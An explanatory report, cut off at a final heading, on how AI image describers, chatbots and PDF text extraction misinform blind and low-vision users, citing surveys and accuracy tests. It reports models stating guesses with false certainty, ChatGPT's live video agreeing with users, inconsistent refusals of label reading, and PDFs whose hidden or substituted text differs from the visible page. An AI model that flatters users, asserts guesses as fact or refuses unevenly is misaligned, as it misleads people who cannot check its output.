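# How AI misinforms blind and low-vision users, and who has to check it

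## How do blind and low-vision people read a screen, and where does AI come in?

Blind and low-vision (BLV) people cannot see a screen, or see it only partly or with magnification. They use computers and phones through assistive technology, mainly screen readers, which turn on-screen content into speech or braille, and magnifiers, which enlarge part of the display. Many have recently started using artificial intelligence (AI) systems as well, to describe photographs, explain documents and carry out tasks on websites. These systems sometimes produce false statements, and a person who cannot see the original has fewer ways to detect them. Part of the difficulty is that a screen reader does not normally work from the picture on the screen.

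### From the page to speech and braille

The most common screen readers are JAWS and NVDA on Windows and VoiceOver on Apple devices. WebAIM, a web accessibility organisation at Utah State University, surveys screen reader users every few years. Of the 1,780 people who answered *Screen Reader User Survey #11* (2026), 55% named JAWS as their main desktop screen reader and 33% named NVDA. About 92% also used a screen reader on a phone or tablet. The sample leans towards North America, where JAWS is most popular, while NVDA leads by a wide margin in Asia and Africa.

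A browser uses a web page's code to build the picture that sighted people see. It also builds an accessibility tree, a structured list of the page's objects that it gives to assistive tools instead of the picture. According to MDN's *Accessibility tree*, an entry in a reference work for web developers, an object in the tree can have a role (the kind of thing it is, such as a link or a checkbox), a name (what to call it), a state (such as checked or unchecked) and a description that adds detail. Browsers leave out hidden elements and containers that serve only the layout.

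A List Apart's *Semantics to Screen Readers* traces what happens when a user presses the key for the next item. The screen reader sends a request to the browser through the accessibility API, a standard interface in the operating system. The browser finds the next element and returns its role and name, which the screen reader speaks. If the user then activates the item, the command goes back through the API to the browser, and the website receives it as an ordinary click.

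NVDA can read a screen without a visible picture. Its Screen Curtain feature turns the display black for privacy, and NVDA goes on reading. But NV Access' *NVDA 2024.1 User Guide* notes that the curtain blocks optical character recognition (OCR), which extracts text from an image of the screen.

A screen reader speaks one item at a time, so its user has to move through a page to reach the part that matters, which a sighted reader can find by glancing at the layout. Screen readers have commands to read the next line or item, read continuously, jump between headings, links or form fields, and list every element of one type. On a long page, 68% of respondents to WebAIM's survey go to the headings first, including 72% of self-described advanced users and 41% of beginners. This only works if the page's author has marked the headings as headings, because text that is merely large and bold won't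 appear in the list.

A braille display presents the same information by raising and lowering pins in a row of cells, which the user reads by touch. Space is short, so NVDA shortens "button" to "btn", "link" to "lnk" and "second-level heading" to "h2". Most displays show a single line, but there are a few larger devices. *The Week's News in Access Technology* (Top Tech Tidbits, 2026) lists an app that shows up to ten lines on the Dot Pad X, a tactile tablet. Braille hardware is too expensive for many people. A Brazilian software developer interviewed for *"Game Changer" or "Overenthusiastic Drunk Acquaintance"?* (Cha, Jackson and colleagues, 2026) said a display costs around 20,000 reais, or about US$4,000.

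### A button with an icon

Suppose an audio player has a button that shows only a crossed-out loudspeaker. A sighted user recognises the icon and sees from its colour that muting is on. The accessibility tree has to give the same information in words: the role is toggle button, the name is "Mute" and the state is pressed. A screen-reader user then hears something like "Mute toggle button pressed", an example from *Button Pattern*, a guide by the World Wide Web Consortium, which sets web standards. The guide says the name must stay the same when the state changes. If the name changed to "Unmute" while the state was "pressed", the listener would be unsure whether the sound was on.

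A button can look right and still lack any of these facts. If the developer builds it from a generic container instead of a real button element, it has no role, and the screen reader cannot identify what the user has landed on, as Boxhall, Gash and Kearney point out in *The Accessibility Tree*. If pressing the button changes only the icon, the state is missing. If the icon has no text behind it, the button has no name.

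PowerMapper, which makes website-testing software, tested many versions of screen readers at their default settings for *button containing img with no alt* (2024). The test button contained only an image with no text description, in a file named 1234.png.

| Screen reader and browser | What the user hears |
|---|---|
| NVDA 2024.4, Chrome 131 | "Button, unlabeled graphic", then a hint that the context menu can supply a description |
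| NVDA 2024.4, Firefox 128 | "Button" |
| JAWS 2024, Chrome 131 | "Unlabeled one button" |
| VoiceOver on macOS 14.6, Safari 17.6 | "Button" |

None of these announcements conveys what the button does. Some older combinations were worse. Window-Eyes 8.4, a screen reader, read the file name as "Twelve thirty four button". JAWS 14 with Internet Explorer used whatever text came before the button as its name, so the user heard a wrong name and had no sign that it was wrong.

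AI products have had unlabeled buttons too. For *I look at it as the king of knowledge*, Adnin and Das (2024) interviewed 19 blind people in early 2024, and all of them demonstrated that ChatGPT's buttons for copying, regenerating and downvoting an answer had no labels. Users had to learn what each button did by trial and error or avoid using it.

### Low vision

Many people with low vision read partly by sight and partly by ear. They enlarge text, switch to a high-contrast or inverted colour scheme, and often turn on speech for long passages. Some have tunnel vision, while others see a general blur. One developer interviewed by Cha and colleagues reported 2% useful vision.

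The screen reader NVDA gained a built-in magnifier in version 2026.2. The magnifier enlarges the screen up to 50 times and can invert the colours or turn them grey, according to *In-Process 8th September 2026* (2026), the newsletter of NVDA's developer, NV Access. The enlarged view can follow the mouse, the keyboard focus or the screen reader's position, so the user can look at what the voice is reading. A keystroke briefly zooms out to show the whole screen.

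That overview key helps because a full-screen magnifier shows only a quarter of the screen at twice the normal size, and one hundredth at ten times. The user can see the source, but only a small part at a time, and can easily miss an error message or column heading outside that part.

### Alt text and WCAG

When a screen reader reaches an image, it reads aloud the alt text, a written description attached to the image. Good alt text depends on what the image is for. A magnifying-glass icon needs the word "Search" when it's on a search button, but a description of the instrument when it's in a catalogue of optical instruments. A purely decorative image should have an empty alt attribute, as the web software company Yoast explains in *The a11y Monthly*, so that screen readers skip it. If the attribute is missing altogether, the screen reader cannot determine whether the image is important.

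The Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG) are W3C's standard for accessible web content, and most accessibility laws rely on them. The W3C working group that writes them has members from companies, disability organisations, universities and public bodies. Version 2.2, published in October 2023, contains 86 success criteria, each a testable requirement with a number and a level. Level A covers the most basic needs, AA goes further, and AAA is the strictest. The levels are cumulative, so a page conforms at AA only if it meets every A and AA criterion. Laws and contracts usually require AA. W3C advises against requiring AAA for entire websites, because some content cannot meet all the AAA criteria.

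### Where AI stands between the user and the information

People can now use AI to describe images that lack alt text. A vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and answers in text, can describe a photograph, a chart or the label on a tin. Be My AI does this inside Be My Eyes, an app that began by connecting blind people with sighted volunteers over video. Microsoft's Seeing AI, another phone app, and Picture Smart, a feature built into JAWS, also describe images. General chatbots such as ChatGPT and Google's Gemini accept pictures too. In WebAIM's survey, 60% of respondents reported using AI for image description, the most common use.

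The same models can help with unlabelled buttons. In June 2026 a user in the AppleVis forum thread *[New Add-on] Vision Assistant Pro* reported that this Gemini-powered extension to NVDA had described such buttons on a site where NVDA's own OCR had failed. The user then hears a name that a model inferred from the icon rather than one a developer wrote.

NVDA's developers added AI image descriptions that ran on the user's own computer, then put the words "Could be" in front of each one and warned against relying on them in high-stakes situations. *Add warnings to AI image descriptions*, NVDA's note on the change, gives the reason as hallucination, in which an AI system states as fact something its source does not support. This happened most with material other than photographs. Shah (2026) later asked on the NVDA mailing list what had happened to the feature, in *Status of AI-powered image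 description feature*, and another member replied that it had been removed from the test builds "for now" after testers complained about quality.

Blind and low-vision people also use AI to read documents. They give a file or passage to ChatGPT, Gemini, Anthropic's Claude or Microsoft Copilot and ask for a summary or a particular fact. One developer interviewed by Cha and colleagues needed to read a table of running processes that a Linux command had printed as plain text. His screen reader couldn't detect the table's columns, so he had to memorise their names and order and then listen word by word. Now he pastes the output into ChatGPT and asks his question. Others in the study had AI convert badly structured PDFs into web pages that their screen readers could navigate. In each case, the user reads the AI's version instead of the original.

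An AI agent operates a website for the user by clicking, typing and navigating. OpenAI added one to ChatGPT in July 2025, and Perplexity built one into its Comet browser the same month. An agent can spare the user from working through an unlabelled checkout form one field at a time. But the user no longer follows each step, and may know only what the agent reports.

AI also writes web pages. GitHub Copilot suggests code as a programmer types, and the code editor Cursor produces much larger blocks of code on request. BLV people who read these pages have not chosen to use AI and usually cannot tell that anyone did. If the generated code contains an icon button with no name, the screen reader speaks "Button", just as it would if a human programmer had made the same mistake.

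### Who can check with a glance

Adnin and Das showed participants how Be My AI described a photograph of a man walking a dog. The description put a white cane in his left hand and the leash in his right, but the photograph shows the reverse. It also identified the animal as a guide dog, although the photograph shows no harness. A sighted person can check both details in a second or two.

The blind participants had to reason their way towards an answer. Three of them doubted a further detail, that the dog was a Rottweiler, one because guide dogs are seldom that breed. Another asked the app to prove that this was a guide dog, and it replied that it had assumed so from the cane. General knowledge and persistent questions helped them challenge these details but could not establish which hand held the cane.

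Blind users can check AI output more easily when the source is text. They can go back to a contract or a program and read it, but only at the speed of speech, and they can't spot a problem at a glance as a sighted colleague might. One developer told Cha and colleagues that checking code character by character could take a whole day. For diagrams and screen layouts, participants often had no direct way to check. They had to ask a sighted co-worker, and many had turned to AI so they could ask co-workers less often. One participant, speaking of AI tools, described blind people as "the group that's probably least able to tell whether they're hallucinating or not".

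*More Than Just Access* (Dey, Saifuzzaman and Akter, 2026) reports much the same from 19 screen reader users in the United States. One participant caught a wrong measurement only because they already knew the subject. People tend to ask about things they do not know, so this check is weakest where they need it most. The paper also compares the AI with the relative who used to read the label. A relative can look again and may admit to being unsure, whereas a model's wrong answer can sound as confident as a right one.

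Both studies rely on what blind and low-vision people reported in interviews. Neither included a sighted comparison group, so they show that the difference exists and how people experience it at work and at home, but not how large it is. Sighted users also miss fluently worded errors, and looking at a picture or document doesn't help them catch a false claim about something outside it.

Some services offer human help. Aira connects users to trained interpreters, and Top Tech Tidbits (2026) describes Be My Eyes Workplace, a product from February 2026, as a combination of AI and human support. Most of Dey and colleagues' participants used AI regularly. As a group, they gave AI small everyday requests and took financial, medical and navigation questions to a person, a division that works only if users can tell beforehand which questions will matter.

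## How often do AI descriptions of photos and labels mislead?

About one in five blind and low-vision people who use AI to describe images say that a mistake in a description has hurt them, according to a survey by the American Foundation for the Blind (AFB), a US non-profit. *The AI Quagmire* (Silverman, Whistler and colleagues, 2026) reports that 1,735 adults in the United States answered the survey between July and October 2025. Of these, 1,070 had a disability or health condition, and 368 were blind or had low vision. All of them already used AI at least occasionally. Across the whole sample, 84% had jobs and 72% held at least a bachelor's degree, so the results describe well-educated AI users rather than blind and low-vision people in general.

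Hanuschock and Silverman (2026), in *Innovation for Access*, found that 79% of the blind and low-vision respondents, or 290 people, used AI visual descriptions. Of these, 93% used them for reading text, 78% for photos and 76% for details of an object, such as what is in a can. Just over half (51%) used them every day.

### Who reports harm

Of the 290 BLV users, 61 (21%) reported a mistake that hurt them, compared with 9% of sighted people with other disabilities and 9% of people with no disability. Since the two sighted groups had the same rate, something about being blind, or about how blind people use these tools, must explain the difference, rather than disability in general.

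One respondent photographed a tube of skin medication and asked for the directions. The AI answered "chew 4 tablets 2 times per day". The user could tell this was wrong for an ointment, but would have had no reason to doubt an incorrect number of daily applications. Another respondent used AI to read and fill in tax forms that did not work with a screen reader. A sighted person checked the forms and caught errors that would have led to serious filing mistakes.

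Hanuschock and Silverman offer two plausible explanations for the higher rate. BLV users cannot confirm a description by looking, and some use descriptions for riskier tasks, such as reading medical and financial papers. In a separate survey of 86 BLV users of AI image tools, Garg, Tang and colleagues (2026) found in *It's trained by non-disabled people* that 45% would rely mostly or almost always on AI alone to read a medication label, although several of the tools warn against it. But the AFB report does not break the harms down by task, so it can't show how much of the difference comes from riskier uses.

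A simpler explanation is that BLV users ask for far more descriptions. Only 9% of sighted users in the AFB survey used them daily, against 51% of BLV users, and the report does not adjust for this. Suppose a daily user asks for seven descriptions a week, a weekly user for one, and everyone else for one a month. BLV users then average about four a week and sighted users about one. If each description carried the same small risk for everyone, and 9% of sighted users had come to harm, close to 30% of BLV users would have too. The reported figure is 21%. (The published percentages for how often sighted users use descriptions add up to 110, but correcting either of the two larger ones barely changes the result.)

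So frequency alone could produce the gap, and the survey does not show that any single description is more dangerous to a blind person. It doesn't rule that out either, because the data are self-reported and people can only report the mistakes they found out about. A blind user who took the wrong dose and never learned of it would count as unharmed.

People who cannot compare a description with the picture will notice fewer of its faults, which also affects the accuracy ratings. Among disabled users, 59% called AI descriptions "mostly accurate" and 27% called them only "somewhat accurate", compared with 52% and 36% of nondisabled users. But the differences are modest, and the disabled group includes 168 sighted people. Some of the favorable ratings may also be deserved, because the descriptions have improved.

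### Accurate descriptions and less accurate answers

A diary study shows the size and limits of that improvement. In *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information*, Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues (2026) gave 20 blind and low-vision people an app modelled on Seeing AI and Be My AI, and recorded 551 uses over two weeks. The app ran on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. Participants took a photo, heard a description and could then ask questions about it. The researchers checked the descriptions and answers against the photos.

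The opening descriptions averaged 2.9 out of 3 for accuracy. In an earlier study by the same group, which used an older kind of captioning model, descriptions averaged 1.96 and only 32% earned full marks.

Participants asked follow-up questions in 68% of the entries, usually to get a small visual detail or the exact words on a label. The app did much worse on these requests, answering 22.2% incorrectly and declining to answer another 10.8%. At least one hallucination appeared in 34.6% of answers about text or graphics. These were small, believable errors, such as a wrong address, a wrong cooking time, or 100 mg instead of 200 mg.

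An accurate first description gives users good reason to trust the app, and they then ask about details it describes less reliably. Some participants asked these follow-up questions to identify medicines, confirm doses or look for allergens. Their average trust rating was 3.76 out of 5, close to "somewhat trustworthy", and their average satisfaction rating was 4.13.

Whether the app abstained did not depend only on how hard the question was. It refused to read names or addresses on letters for some participants, apparently because the content was sensitive, but read out salary details and full names from medical labels for others. Users cannot tell from this kind of refusal whether the text was legible.

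All 20 participants were experienced users of such apps and knew the researchers were recording their use. Some contributed 5 entries and others as many as 62, so the averages give more weight to the heaviest users. The study is still useful because participants asked their own questions about things they needed to know.

### What a model does with a bad photograph

Many errors begin with a poor photo. A blind person photographing a tin may hold it too close, cut off half the name or turn the label on its side, and cannot check the screen. Two-thirds of those who answered the question in Garg and colleagues' survey said taking a good photo was the hardest part of getting a description. Most needed two or three attempts. Only six of the 86 felt very or extremely confident that they knew why a photo had failed. One totally blind AFB respondent complained of constantly hearing that there was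 too little light and wished the phone would turn on its torch automatically.

Blur, glare and bad framing all remove evidence. A vision-language model nevertheless produces an answer, one word at a time, and it favours words that are probable given both the picture and the text it learned from. In a simplified form, the probability of a label given a photo depends on two factors:

P(label | photo) ∝ P(photo | label) × P(label)

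A model's choice of label depends on how well the photo fits the label and how common the label is in general. Suppose that Pepsi turns up nine times as often as Sprite in a model's training data. If the photo is sharp and its lettering fits Sprite a thousand times better than Pepsi, the model gives Sprite a probability of about 99%. If the name is out of frame and the visible cardboard fits both drinks equally well, the odds are nine to one for Pepsi, whatever is in the box. Real models do not calculate the two factors separately, but the example shows why a model tends to fill in a missing name with a popular brand.

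In the second part of their work, Garg and colleagues tested four models on photos that blind people had taken. One badly framed photo showed a twelve-pack of Sprite Zero in blue packaging. Three models called it Pepsi Zero and the fourth called it Dr Pepper Zero. In another photo, only "Tid" and "DS" were visible, and two models correctly identified the product as Tide Pods. Filling gaps is often helpful, but the listener cannot tell from the answer which part of a name the model read and which part it filled in.

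A model can mistake a product for a common brand even when it reads the words on the package correctly. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash described a rotated box of Select Choice granola bars as Quaker brand, but later in the same description it reported the words "SELECT CHOICE" on the box.

### The product-photo test

Garg and colleagues selected 1,859 photos from VizWiz, a research collection of pictures that blind people took when they wanted help with something. Each photo showed a single packaged product. Of these photos, 729 were clear. In the other 1,130, at least four of five paid annotators had flagged a problem such as blur, bad framing or rotation. The team kept only photos in which sighted people could still tell what the product was.

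Each model described every photo. Four researchers then judged the 7,436 descriptions without knowing which model had written them. A description counted as correct only if it gave the product, the brand and the variety, such as the flavour, without a serious error.

| Condition of the photo | Photos | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Llama 3.2 90B | Molmo 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 729 | 98.5% | 95.7% | 86.1% | 86.8% |
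| One flaw | 460 | 82.8% | 78.7% | 55.7% | 48.3% |
| Several flaws | 670 | 69.4% | 66.9% | 36.1% | 27.8% |

Blind people took both the clear and the flawed photos. GPT-4.1 described almost all of the clear ones correctly, but only 74.9% of the flawed ones. Blur lowered accuracy the most. When blur was the only problem, GPT-4.1 got 78% right, compared with 84% for bad framing and 89% for rotation. It got 57% right when photos were both blurred and rotated. There were too few overexposed photos to measure the effect of glare.

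A tiny movement of the hand could determine whether the models identified a product correctly. All four failed on a blurred, sideways photo of a box of Mucinex, a cough medicine, with half of the letter M outside the frame. Three of the four got it right in a second photo that was still blurred and sideways but showed the whole M. A user who can't see the screen wouldn't know to shift the phone slightly, because the wrong product name they hear gives no hint that the framing was at fault.

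A quarter of GPT-4.1's descriptions of flawed photos failed, but fewer may have contained a falsehood, because leaving out the flavour was enough to fail. The prompt may have worsened the results by telling the models to avoid vague language, which could encourage them to guess when it would be better to express doubt. On the other hand, the selection left out the worst photos. Garg and colleagues cite an earlier study by Davis and colleagues, which found that only 46% of 265 photos of medication packages from the same collection were legible.

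The test is also easier than finding out many of the things people want to know, because product, brand and variety are usually in large print on the front of a package. The team could not reliably score ingredients or expiry dates, which the survey respondents also wanted. This probably explains why a rounded label alone made almost no difference to accuracy in the test, even though respondents complained about rounded containers and one could not get all the instructions from an eye-drop bottle. Small print that disappears around the side is harder to read than "Great Value kidney beans" on the front of a tin. For small print, the diary study's 34.6% is probably the better guide, at least for models of that generation.

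Llama and Molmo lost far more accuracy than the two commercial models when photos were bad. Anyone can download these two and run them without sending pictures to a company, and many users want that privacy. In the AFB survey, 60% of description users preferred AI to a human reader for sensitive documents if the tool did not save or share the images, but only 17% of disabled users did if a technology company would receive them. For now, the more private models make more errors. The versions tested were too large to run on a phone, and Garg and colleagues found that smaller ones performed worse.

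### Misreading, invention, omission and false certainty

A misreading gives the wrong value for something that is in the picture. The 100 mg dose is one example. Another respondent to Garg and colleagues' survey said the AI had identified her tinned pears as peaches, to which her husband is severely allergic. Misreadings are hard to catch because they are so close to the truth. Tins of pears and peaches feel the same, and either would make sense in the cupboard.

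AI descriptions can include details that aren't in the picture at all. When shown the yellow lid of a single-serving tea capsule, the AI model Molmo described a blue box of Land O'Lakes butter and listed the text on it, including the company's postcode in Minnesota. Long, specific answers like this can sound more trustworthy than short ones. Some invented details are absurd enough to recognize, such as a chewable ointment, but a person who has just picked up an unknown package has little to compare the description with.

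Survey respondents encountered omissions more often than any other type of error. On a scale from 1 (never) to 6 (very frequently), descriptions that were accurate but lacked critical information averaged 3.8, while completely made-up descriptions averaged 2.7. One person wanted to know whether a package held pork chops or neck bones and learned only that it was "a package of meat". That user could tell that something was missing, but someone who asks what a product is and hears only its name, without the allergy warning printed below it, doesn't know there is a warning to ask about.

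False certainty means that a model states a guess as confidently as a word it read clearly, sometimes in the same sentence. This makes the other errors more harmful, because the user can't tell from the wording which answers to check. More than half of the survey's respondents said they rarely, very rarely or never verified a product description with a sighted person.

### When the picture does not contain the answer

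An AI assistant should sometimes decline to answer, for example when asked to read a parcel label that faces away from the camera. *Evaluating Multimodal Language Models as Visual Assistants for Visually Impaired Users* (Karamolegkou, Nikandrou et al., 2025) included questions of this kind in a wider test of AI as a visual aid. The researchers first surveyed 106 people with visual impairments, recruited through an online research panel. Of these, 87% used AI as a visual assistant or would consider it. Respondents complained most about inaccuracy, and often added that they struggled to verify what the AI told them.

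The team then built five tests around the tasks people had described: captioning photos, answering questions about photos, reading braille, recognising objects in video and answering questions about video. They tested thirteen freely available models, none with more than 11 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). These models are small by current standards, so readers can infer little from the results about the best commercial systems. The results are more relevant to tools that run on a user's own device.

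A model answered "Amazon" when asked what was written on a parcel, even though the video did not show enough to answer.

Anders Søgaard, one of the study's authors, told a science journalist that "the most difficult questions receive the most confident answers" (Hildebrandt, 2026, *When AI sounds certain, blind users have to trust it*). This is his impression of the outputs, not a finding of the study, because the five tests scored right answers and abstentions but not how confident the wording was.

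Some captions were accurate but too generic to be much use. The captioning test included 324 photos with culturally specific content. Six models did about as well on these as on ordinary photos, while others scored at least 20 points lower on a 100-point scale. The researchers read 100 captions from each of the two best models and found that about a third were accurate but generic. One photo showed a South Korean 500-won coin with a red-crowned crane. The caption described an elegant coin with a bird in flight and inscriptions that hinted at its cultural significance, but it didn't give the coin's value, which a person holding it would want to know.

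Users who do not speak English fare worse. The team translated 500 questions from blind users into 34 languages. The two best models in English scored 76% and 72%, partly because they had trained on data from the same collection. In the other languages they scored 17% and 31%. The best model outside English, Qwen2-VL from the Chinese company Alibaba, scored 45%. Hildebrandt's article attributes the difference partly to the models having trained on much more English text. That can't be the whole explanation, because the models did almost as badly in widely used languages as in rare ones. Some kept replying in English to questions in other languages, so part of the drop probably comes from failing to follow instructions rather than failing to interpret the photo.

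Researchers asked eight models to transcribe English sentences shown as images of braille. On a scale of 0 to 100 that measures how closely the output matches the correct text, seven models scored 10 or below, and Qwen2-VL scored 74. Further training on up to 100,000 braille sentences raised Llama 3.2's score from 8.5 to above 75, which suggests that the models did poorly mainly because they had seen too few examples. The test images showed computer-drawn dots with artificial blemishes. Raised dots on paper, visible only by their shadows, are likely to be harder to read.

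The models also had trouble with equipment that blind people use. One video showed a liquid level indicator, which hangs on the rim of a cup and sounds when the drink nears the top. The model called it a measuring cup.

### Long replies to short questions

A description can also mislead by burying the one fact the user wanted. *Say It My Way* (Zamiri Zeraati, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a University of Maryland study published in February 2026, followed 11 blind people through a laboratory session, ten days of ordinary use and a final interview, and collected 418 interactions. Be My AI often gave lengthy answers instead of the specific information users needed, according to an October report on the study, *AI can describe a picture, but it still struggles to understand* (Mirchandani, 2026).

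Be My AI's replies were typically ten times as long as what participants typed or dictated. A typical conversation took three turns, and the longest took 21. Participants kept going because they needed another photo, found an answer unclear, or were curious. In the laboratory, the researchers taught them ways to narrow the replies, such as telling the app they only cared about finding the soup box. Participants used these techniques at home too and came up with others. But the app could not store these preferences, so each new conversation started with long replies again.

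Most interactions succeeded. Others failed because the photo lacked the information, the app could not do what the user wanted, or the model made a mistake. The model estimated distances poorly. It also described positions relative to the edges of the photo, so a correct description such as "on the left of the image" could still lead a user to reach in the wrong place if the phone was at an angle. The app gave little or no help with aiming the camera, so users often learned that a photo was unusable only after taking it and listening to the reply.

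### Newer models and live video

The error rates for blind people's own photos come from GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and other models from 2024 and 2025. Models have improved a great deal since then, so the rates may be lower today. But a lower average error rate would not be enough by itself. Someone who photographs the same pill bottle every week needs the right answer each time, even though the angle changes slightly and the light varies. Three of the four models changed their answer between the two Mucinex photos, when half a letter came into view.

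In *Probing the Gaps in ChatGPT Live Video Chat for Real-World Assistance* (2025), eight blind or visually impaired people used ChatGPT's live video mode for indoor and outdoor tasks, with two researchers beside them to step in if there was danger. The participants encountered hallucinations, a tendency to agree with whatever they had just said, and replies that assumed they could see. *VIABench*, a July 2026 test that uses videos collected from blind people, reports that the models tested still struggle to give full support, above all when they have to warn the user at the right moment without being asked.

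## How can a document look right and be read aloud wrongly?

A PDF (Portable Document Format) file of a contract or medicine leaflet usually contains the words as text, so a screen reader doesn't have to recover them from pixels, as an AI model does with a photograph. The file stores the shapes on the page separately from the information that software uses to identify the characters. If the two don't match, the page looks right but the screen reader reads something else aloud. A sighted colleague can't catch the error by looking at the page.

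### Drawing a letter and extracting it

A PDF stores text as character codes, each with a font and a position. The font contains a drawing, called a glyph, for each code. A viewer such as Adobe Acrobat places each glyph on the page, and a sighted person recognises the letters. The viewer can display the glyphs without identifying the letters they represent.

A screen reader does need the letters, so software converts each code into Unicode, the standard that gives every letter, digit and symbol a number. The result is the document's text layer, the characters that software can extract. Liu and Ming (2026), in *What Users See Is Not What Models Read*, describe the usual procedure:

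1. If the font has a ToUnicode table, the software looks up the code there and takes the character listed.
2. If there is no such table, it turns to the font's encoding, which links codes to glyph names, and infers the character from the name.
3. If the encoding is missing too, it treats the code itself as a Unicode number.

Programs handle missing or unclear entries differently, so two of them can extract different text from one file.

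A PDF can also store replacement text for part of a page in an attribute called ActualText. Adobe's *Reading PDF Files Through the DOM Interface* gives the example of an illuminated initial, which appears on the page as an ornament but should be read aloud as a letter. *PDF/A-3u as an archival format for Accessible mathematics* (2014) uses the attribute to give blind readers a formula's typesetting code instead of its scattered symbols.

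In one of Liu and Ming's test files, the page uses code 52, which the font draws as an R. The ToUnicode table should map that code to Unicode number 0052, which is R, but it maps it to 0041, which is A. The viewer uses the font's drawing and displays R, while the extraction software uses the table and returns A. The same thing happens to every R in that font. A listener will usually notice a wrong letter because it produces a nonsense word, but a wrong digit produces a believable price or dose.

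The PDF standard does not require the text drawn on the page to match the text that software extracts. The standard added ToUnicode to support search and accessibility in fonts with unusual character codes, and ToUnicode is independent of the drawn characters by design.

### Four kinds of mismatch

Liu and Ming found 25 ways in which the extracted text can differ from the visible page. Three of them replace visible text with different text. One can turn an R into an A, and the ActualText attribute can replace whole words. In one example, the page shows "SAFE" and the attribute contains "FRAUD".

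Another eleven involve text that is in the file but invisible on the page. It may be transparent, too small to see, behind a picture, outside the page's edges or on a layer that is switched off. In one test, a reader sees the review code "LARK-27", but the extracted text has three more characters at the end.

Three change the reading order, the sequence in which software receives the text. A PDF can list its text in any sequence, because each piece has its own coordinates. A program that creates a two-column layout may write the whole left column into the file before the right one. This is correct for a newspaper article and wrong for a table. Here is an invented dosage table, with a letter for each cell:

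| Medicine | Dose |
|---|---|
| A: Amlodipine | B: 5 mg |
| C: Metformin | D: 500 mg |
| E: Warfarin | F: 2 mg |

Suppose a table lists medicines in one column and doses in the next, with rows for amlodipine 5 mg, metformin 500 mg and warfarin 2 mg. A sighted person reads across the rows. If the file stores the table column by column, software that follows the stored order reads "Amlodipine, metformin, warfarin, 5 mg, 500 mg, 2 mg". The listener hears "5 mg" right after "warfarin", a blood thinner whose dose on the page is 2 mg. A spelling check or word count would miss the error, because every word is correct and none is missing. A listener who suspects the problem can match the first name with the first dose, and so on. But if metformin's dose were blank, they would hear three names and two doses, and couldn't tell which medicine had no dose. WCAG's rule on meaningful sequence covers this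 kind of error.

The other eight mismatches occur when font decoding fails. When a font's tables are missing or incomplete, programs have to guess, and their guesses differ. One test page shows "ABC", but some programs extract "CAB". On another, English text comes out as Chinese, Japanese or Korean characters.

Liu and Ming define agreement between the page and the text by comparing V(D), the set of claims a person can see in document D, with Xₑ(D), the set of claims in the text that program e extracts from it. The extracted text is sound if Xₑ(D) contains no important claim that is absent from V(D) or contradicts it. It is complete if Xₑ(D) omits nothing from V(D) that would change the result of the reader's task. If a person hears that the warfarin dose is 5 mg but the page shows a different dose, the text is neither sound nor complete, because it adds a false dose and omits the true one.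 The definition depends on e because the same file can pass in one program and fail in another.

### What NVDA, JAWS and VoiceOver receive

On Windows, a screen reader gets a PDF's content from Acrobat through an accessibility interface, much as it gets a web page from a browser. WebbIE's *Source Code for Module NVDAObjects.IAccessible.adobeAcrobat*, an older copy of part of the NVDA screen reader's code, shows the interface in use.

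Adobe's *Reading PDF Files Through MSAA* specifies that Acrobat gives the screen reader an element's alt text or ActualText if it has either, and otherwise the text in the page's drawing commands. Acrobat also presents an element with ActualText as having no parts, so a screen reader can't use this interface to reach the words on the page. According to Adobe's *Accessibility features in PDFs*, Acrobat converts characters to Unicode when a screen reader is reading, and the conversion fails if Acrobat can't determine how the font maps to characters.

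A PDF's tags mark its headings, paragraphs, lists and tables, and should set the order in which the text is read. W3C's *User Agent Support Notes for PDF Techniques* explains that this logical order is independent of the layout. A PDF without tags looks the same, but Acrobat has to infer its structure, and Adobe warns that it often reads items in the wrong order or leaves them out.

Users can change how Acrobat chooses the reading order. Adobe's *Accessibility features* describes a recommended setting that infers the order from the layout, one that goes left to right and top to bottom, and one that follows the order in which the file stores the text. With an untagged copy of the dosage table, the left-to-right setting should give each medicine followed by its dose, while the stored order could give all the medicines and then all the doses. Neither setting recognises tables, so the listener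 hears no row or column headings. A user who gets different results from the two settings has found a reading-order problem without seeing the page, but would need a reason to compare them.

The LaTeX Project, which develops typesetting software widely used in mathematics, recorded NVDA reading a short technical document in two PDF viewers. In the untagged version, NVDA misread a matrix with 1 and 2 in the top row and 3 and 4 below. In Acrobat it read down the columns, as "thirteen twenty four", and in Foxit it read "3 4 1 2". In both viewers, it read a footnote in the middle of the word "document", which was split between two columns. It also didn't indicate superscripts, so a power sounded like two letters side by side.

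A properly tagged version of the document, with the mathematics in a form that NVDA could interpret, solved almost all of these problems. The team advises people to close their eyes when they listen to the bad recordings, because anyone following the text on the page will miss many of the errors.

Many people open PDFs in a web browser, which has its own viewer. PowerMapper's *PDF untagged Screen reader compatibility* (2024) tested one untagged file in 56 combinations of screen reader and browser and found problems in all of them. NVDA announced a level-2 heading in Chrome but none in Firefox. Chrome may have guessed the heading, since a 2024 copy of the code for Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, includes a method for identifying headings by font size. NVDA also read an unlabelled picture before the main text in Edge but after it in Chrome. An older version of VoiceOver, on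 macOS 10.15, left out all the main text.

Correct tags don't guarantee a correct reading in a browser. In PowerMapper's *PDFs Screen reader compatibility* (2025), tables with properly marked headers worked in 36% of tests, and headings worked in 47%. The figures include older software, and the testers left every screen reader on its default settings. The LaTeX Project got its good results in Acrobat and Foxit, not browsers, which probably explains much of the difference from PowerMapper's results.

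JAWS may also read a PDF in a different order from the one shown on screen, according to a handout from the American Printing House for the Blind, which points users to Acrobat's reading-order settings. In November 2025 the PDF Association, an industry group, found no improvements to PDF support in JAWS 2026, although authors could already produce PDFs with accessible mathematics.

On a Mac, how a document is read aloud can depend on the viewer. In the AppleVis forum post *Mac OS and PDF Readers*, Ravenpaw (2023) reported that in Apple's Preview, VoiceOver read all the items of a numbered list and then all the numbers, but that it read the same file correctly in Acrobat. Another Mac user, eric_9578 (2025), had the opposite problem. VoiceOver reported PDFs as empty in Acrobat, which a publisher required for checking the proofs of a book. These are individual reports, but they show why changing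 viewers can be a useful first test.

### Innocent causes

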